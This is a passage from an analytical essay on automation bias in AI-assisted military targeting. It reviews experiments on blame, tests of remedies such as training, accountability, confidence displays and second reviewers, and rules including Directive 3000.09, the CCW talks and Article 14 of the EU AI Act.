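Participants blamed the general more for sending the AI than for sending a human, by 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. Oimann and Salatino report no such difference in Japan, but the published results show one there. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the versions, which suggests that some blame moved from the pilot to the general.

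Kneer and Christen later write that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems, the reverse of this result. They may mean that the general who sent an AI still received less blame than a human pilot did. They also see a parallel with experiments by Feier and co-authors, in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating to machines than to people. In Kneer and Christen's study, however, the general did worse by delegating to a machine, so the findings seem to conflict.

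In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz used a dilemma instead of an obvious crime. A missile strike would kill terrorists preparing a suicide bombing but might also kill a child. Commanders have approved the strike, and a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches or cancels it. In the first study, 720 people recruited online each judged one version.

| | Launching was wrong | Cancelling was wrong |
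|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 15% | 26% |
| Drone or AI | 28% | 20% |

Blame followed the same pattern. Cancelling the strike, rather than launching it, raised blame by about 14 points more for the pilot than for the machines, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. A second study, with 549 people, produced a similar result. Participants in the follow-up studies overwhelmingly wanted the strike to go ahead, whoever was deciding, so they did not expect machines to act differently.

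Malle and colleagues think people excuse a pilot for doing what his superiors approved and blame him for going against them, but see a machine as less bound by the chain of command. In a third study of 556 people, they gave the pilot full authority to decide. The extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, a change that just missed statistical significance. If their explanation is right, an officer may expect more criticism for stopping an approved attack than for letting it proceed, which would give her another reason to defer. The pattern might reverse where the public opposed the attack.

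These figures leave out many of the participants. In the first study, Malle and colleagues excluded 29% of the people who judged the AI and 51% of those who judged the drone, because they denied in their explanations that a machine could be a moral agent. Most of those excluded had assigned the machine little or no blame. The finding that people blame machines more than pilots for launching therefore applies only to those who accept that a machine can be a moral agent, and including everyone could easily reverse it. Kneer and Christen's participants may be similarly divided, since an average above the midpoint can include a large minority who find it absurd to blame a robot.

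Experiments outside the military don't settle whether people generally blame machines more or less than humans. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 195 undergraduates about a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless someone diverted it towards one. The students gave an AI 44 points of blame out of 100 and a human 32, whether or not the agent diverted the trolley. In a second experiment, 194 students considered a case where the only way to save the five was to push someone off a footbridge. Their judgements of wrongness depended on what the agent did, not on whether it was human.

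People may want to blame someone even when no suitable person exists. John Danaher calls this mismatch a "retribution gap" and warns that people may look for scapegoats. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that the desire to punish does not justify punishment in such cases. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the debate to an older dispute over how much attitudes such as resentment should count in a theory of responsibility. If these attitudes count for little, a survey can predict public anger after a wrongful strike but cannot establish who deserves that anger.

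The surveys also leave out the person to whom Elish's worry most applies, a supervisor who watches the machine choose and has ten seconds to object. Kneer and Christen's general sends the aircraft and has no chance to stop it, and in the drone dilemma the pilot or the machine decides alone. To find out whether the supervisor would become a crumple zone, researchers could add her to the same stories and vary how much time and information she had. If observers blamed her as much with two seconds as with two minutes, they would be ignoring how little control she had.

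## Trials of remedies and the rules that rely on them

Besides assigning blame for wrongful approvals, an armed force can try to prevent them by training its officers differently, changing what their screens show or giving them more help. Psychologists have tested most of the obvious changes, but hardly ever on weapons crews.

Many trials report only the errors that a remedy prevented, so a remedy can look successful just because it makes people reject more advice, both right and wrong. Suppose software sends the officer 95 correct recommendations to attack and five wrong ones. She accepts four of the wrong ones and rejects two of the correct ones. After a training course, she accepts only two wrong ones but rejects ten correct ones. The course has prevented two wrongful attacks but let eight more enemies through, which is an improvement only if a wrongful attack is more than four times as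 bad as a missed enemy.

### Training with machines that fail

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the aid gave some of them occasional wrong diagnoses. This group later checked the aid more thoroughly than the others did, though still not as thoroughly as they should have.

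In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and co-authors found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. An officer who has learned to doubt the symbols on her screen may therefore be no better at noticing an object that has no symbol.

A recent trial found that training in the use of AI did not make doctors immune to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed the cases with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice and scored 84.9% on average, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73.3%. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show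 whether it helped.

Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as a comparable public sample. They think training may be the reason but say they can't prove it. The academy selects its students before it trains them, so the cadets might have done as well before any training. Their greater knowledge of AI doesn't obviously explain the difference either. They scored about twice as high as the public on a two-question AI quiz, but in the study's statistical model, a person's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The quiz is a crude measure, so AI education may still have mattered. The academy could find out by randomly assigning cadets to take an AI course before or after the test.

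Training also goes out of date. Puscas points out that crews will need additional training for systems that keep learning after the armed forces start using them. Otherwise an officer may have practised spotting last year's failures but not the ones the software has developed since.

### Making people answer for accuracy

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some students accountable for how they did on a simulated flight task. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

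In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and co-authors tested the same approach on airline pilots in a simulator. Imposing accountability on these professionals made no significant difference, perhaps because they already felt responsible enough, as most officers probably do. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more conscientious.

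In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research and concluded that accountability encourages careful thought only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, their audience must care about accuracy and how they reached the decision, and they must not know what the audience wants to hear. An officer whose commander plainly wants 1,000 targets hit by morning knows what he wants to hear, and the easiest way to satisfy him is to approve the targets. The prospect of a trial after a disaster also meets these conditions poorly, because the trial would concern one bad outcome rather than how she usually works.

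People can accept more of a machine's errors when rejecting a suggestion takes even a little extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment with emissions tables, some participants had to correct any AI suggestion they flagged as wrong. They accepted more wrong suggestions than participants who only had to flag them. Commanders who make an officer fill in a form to refuse a target, but let her approve one with a single key, are probably making her more likely to approve targets she should refuse.

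### Asking for a judgement before the advice

A person who has to make a judgement first can't just adopt the machine's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when it came before their own judgement than after it.

Asking people to record their own judgment first may also make them resist good advice. Fogliato and co-authors, in *Who Goes First?* (2022), had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not slow them down, but they would have had to study each X-ray anyway. It could slow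 down an officer who receives a finished list of targets, because the officer would have to start examining the evidence behind each one.

Having people answer before they see the advice is not enough by itself. The drone and aircraft experiments all did this, and people still abandoned many correct answers, more than half of them in the drone tasks. Answering first probably helps most when a person has good evidence of her own and time to look at it.

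### Showing confidence and giving reasons

An officer who knows only that the software is right 95% of the time can't tell when to doubt it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a remedy in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that advised them on ice forming on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence level at each moment. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

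This result is among the most encouraging for weapons crews, because the pilots were professionals dealing with a fast-moving problem. But the pilots could feel whether the aircraft was recovering, and weapons crews often lack that kind of feedback.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Showing the AI's confidence brought their trust closer to its accuracy but did not improve their final decisions. Confidence information is useful only if the software is less confident when it is wrong and the person can do better than the software when it is unsure.

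Explanations have a more mixed record. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. But in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and co-authors had 731 participants solve mazes with an AI's help, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a hard answer easier to check.

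These results are compatible if explanations help by making the output easier to check. The explanation "hostile because it is descending" helps an officer who can confirm the descent at a glance, while "hostile because it resembles past threats" only gives her another reason to agree. According to Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti, in a 2025 review, favour designs that get people to verify the output independently, and warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Puscas adds that displays meant to explain an AI's reasoning make the interface more complex, which can itself weaken human control.

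*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the broadest review, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference to this result, which gives little reason to expect much from either remedy. An average over so many tasks could still conceal some in which they help.

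### Planting known errors

Airport scanners sometimes add a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag, then tell the screener whether she caught it. This keeps her in practice at finding things that almost never appear. The equivalent for an officer would be a wrong target planted among the software's recommendations.

Wolfe, Horowitz and co-authors report in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007) that several attempts to stop people from missing rare targets failed. A short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback did reduce these misses, and the benefit lasted into a period with rare targets and no feedback.

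The researchers also found that when targets were rare, people were readier to answer "nothing there" but no worse at telling targets from other objects. A remedy that reverses this tendency should therefore produce more false alarms as well as fewer misses, which means the officer would reject more good recommendations.

If an operator can check 20 targets an hour and one of them is a planted error, she loses 5% of her capacity. She may also approve a planted error, so the system would have to withdraw every one before it reached a weapon. Short practice sessions before a shift, as in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, avoid that danger but don't show how she performs on the real task.

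### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose an officer catches 70% of wrong recommendations. If a colleague is just as good and their misses are unrelated, the two together should catch 91%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, slightly more than one officer working alone.

Experiments give some support to the pessimistic view that adding a second person does not reduce errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and co-authors found that two-person crews made both omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. Sharing a task with a machine can also make people less thorough. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 people inspect pictures of circuit boards. People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 out of five defects. People who thought a robot had already inspected the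 boards found an average of 3.3, although the robot had missed all five.

Having reviewers check targets without seeing each other's answers should help, although they may still share the same poor evidence. Whether it justifies the extra staff time depends on what happens to targets that nobody checks. Suppose the software proposes 40 targets, two of which are wrong, and two officers can each check 20, each independently missing 30% of errors. If they divide the list, they miss 0.6 errors on average. If they both check the same 20, they miss an average of 0.09 errors in that half, but the unchecked half contains one more on average. Checking in pairs is therefore much safer if the weapon attacks only approved targets (an average of 0.09 wrongful attacks rather than 0.6), but much less safe if it attacks everything the officers don't veto (1.09 rather than 0.6).

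The table extends the trials to conditions that few of them tested.

| Remedy | Does it cost good advice? | With ten seconds to decide | With hundreds of targets an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with failures | Unclear | Helps if a check takes only seconds | Extra checking reduces the number she can review |
| Accountability for accuracy | Unclear | Little time for extra effort | Conflicts with pressure for speed |
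| Judgement first | Yes, among the X-ray readers | Leaves less time to weigh the advice | Requires a full look at every target |
| Showing confidence | Only where the machine wrongly reports doubt | Quick to read | Can help her choose what to check |
| Explanations | Often the reverse, as people accept more of everything | Usually too slow, unless very simple | Helps only if reading is quicker than checking |
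| Planted errors | Probably | Practice has to come beforehand | Uses up some reviews |
| Second reviewer | Yes, if either can refuse | The second person may be too late | Doubles the staff for each target |

None of these remedies gives an officer information she lacks. If nothing on her screen distinguishes a friendly aircraft from a missile, a remedy can only make her more or less willing to fire.

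### The American directive

Governments already rely on human supervisors to catch a weapon's mistakes. Faas and colleagues describe a useful test, from Sterz and co-authors, of whether that reliance is reasonable. An overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, knows enough to see when she should, has control of herself (she isn't exhausted, for instance) and is motivated to do the job properly. Rules can give her the power to intervene fairly easily, but the other conditions depend on her working conditions and the evidence she has.

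The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Congressional Research Service has explained that human judgment about how, when, where and why to use the weapon can be enough, even if no one controls it by hand.

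A commander can exercise this judgement before the weapon is active, with time to think, so the directive relies less on human vigilance than people often suppose. But it sets no threshold for "appropriate", so no experiment could show whether an officer's judgement met the standard. The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before the armed forces can develop or use them, but it exempts those that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks under human supervision. The Patriot batteries were doing roughly this in 2003, and it leaves the supervisor very little time to find a mistake.

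A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public.

Other documents suggest a move from having humans approve attacks to having them monitor attacks. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" replacing those where a human initiates them. It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

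If the doctrine's vision became practice, more officers would be on the loop. No published trial shows that people can reliably stop wrongful attacks from that position. According to WTOP News, Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said he can imagine AI choosing targets, but that people would need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". That confidence would have to come mainly from testing the weapon beforehand, since a supervisor can't provide it by watching.

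### The declaration and the Geneva text

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is a non-binding American initiative that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under the text that Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

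The word "mitigate" sets a realistic goal, because training does reduce some errors. But the evidence comes from simulated factories and cockpits, and nobody has shown how large the effect would be in a weapons crew or how long it would last. A state could meet the provision with an afternoon's lecture, or by training its officers well and then giving them only 20 seconds per target.

In Geneva, a group of government experts has been working on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Kahn and colleagues quote the group's provisional text of May 2025, which would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detecting the bias would fall to the organisation more than to the officer, because it would require records of what the officer saw and when, and some way of knowing which of the machine's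 recommendations were wrong.

The group has also discussed controls that don't depend on a supervisor spotting an error. A summary by its chair, which Puscas quotes, would require a person to judge the context in which a weapon operates and to limit its tasks, targets, area and running time. A weapon that can attack only ships, within a stretch of empty sea, for one hour, can't hit a school, even if its supervisor is inattentive. People can set such limits in advance, but they have to foresee who might enter the area.

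Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle its legal status (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate to develop the instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately.

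Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan and the convention works by consensus. The clause on automation bias could therefore change or disappear before 2028, and it may never legally bind states.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in binding law. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

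These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it will not cover military targeting systems. It matters here mainly because it is the most detailed attempt to address automation bias in law.

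People can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. The Pakistani doctors had taken a course on using AI and still did worse when its advice was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the requirement would be hard to enforce and that the Act pays too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Gaube and colleagues (March 2026) say that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

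One clause requires more than awareness. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or another bodily feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The separation matters because crews who worked together in Skitka and Mosier's experiment did no better than individuals. Before the rule takes effect, regulators could test whether separate checks do much better.

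### A rule that someone could test

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces how often harm happens and how severe it is. None of the four sets of rules explicitly requires anyone to measure how many wrong recommendations a supervisor catches or how many correct ones she rejects. An armed force could measure both in exercises by planting errors among realistic targets and presenting them at the pace it expects in war.

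The exercise would need many planted errors to measure how often an officer catches them. If she catches 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If she catches 160 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 74% to 86%. The result would also apply only to errors like the planted ones, so the designers would have to include some that the software's makers had not thought of.
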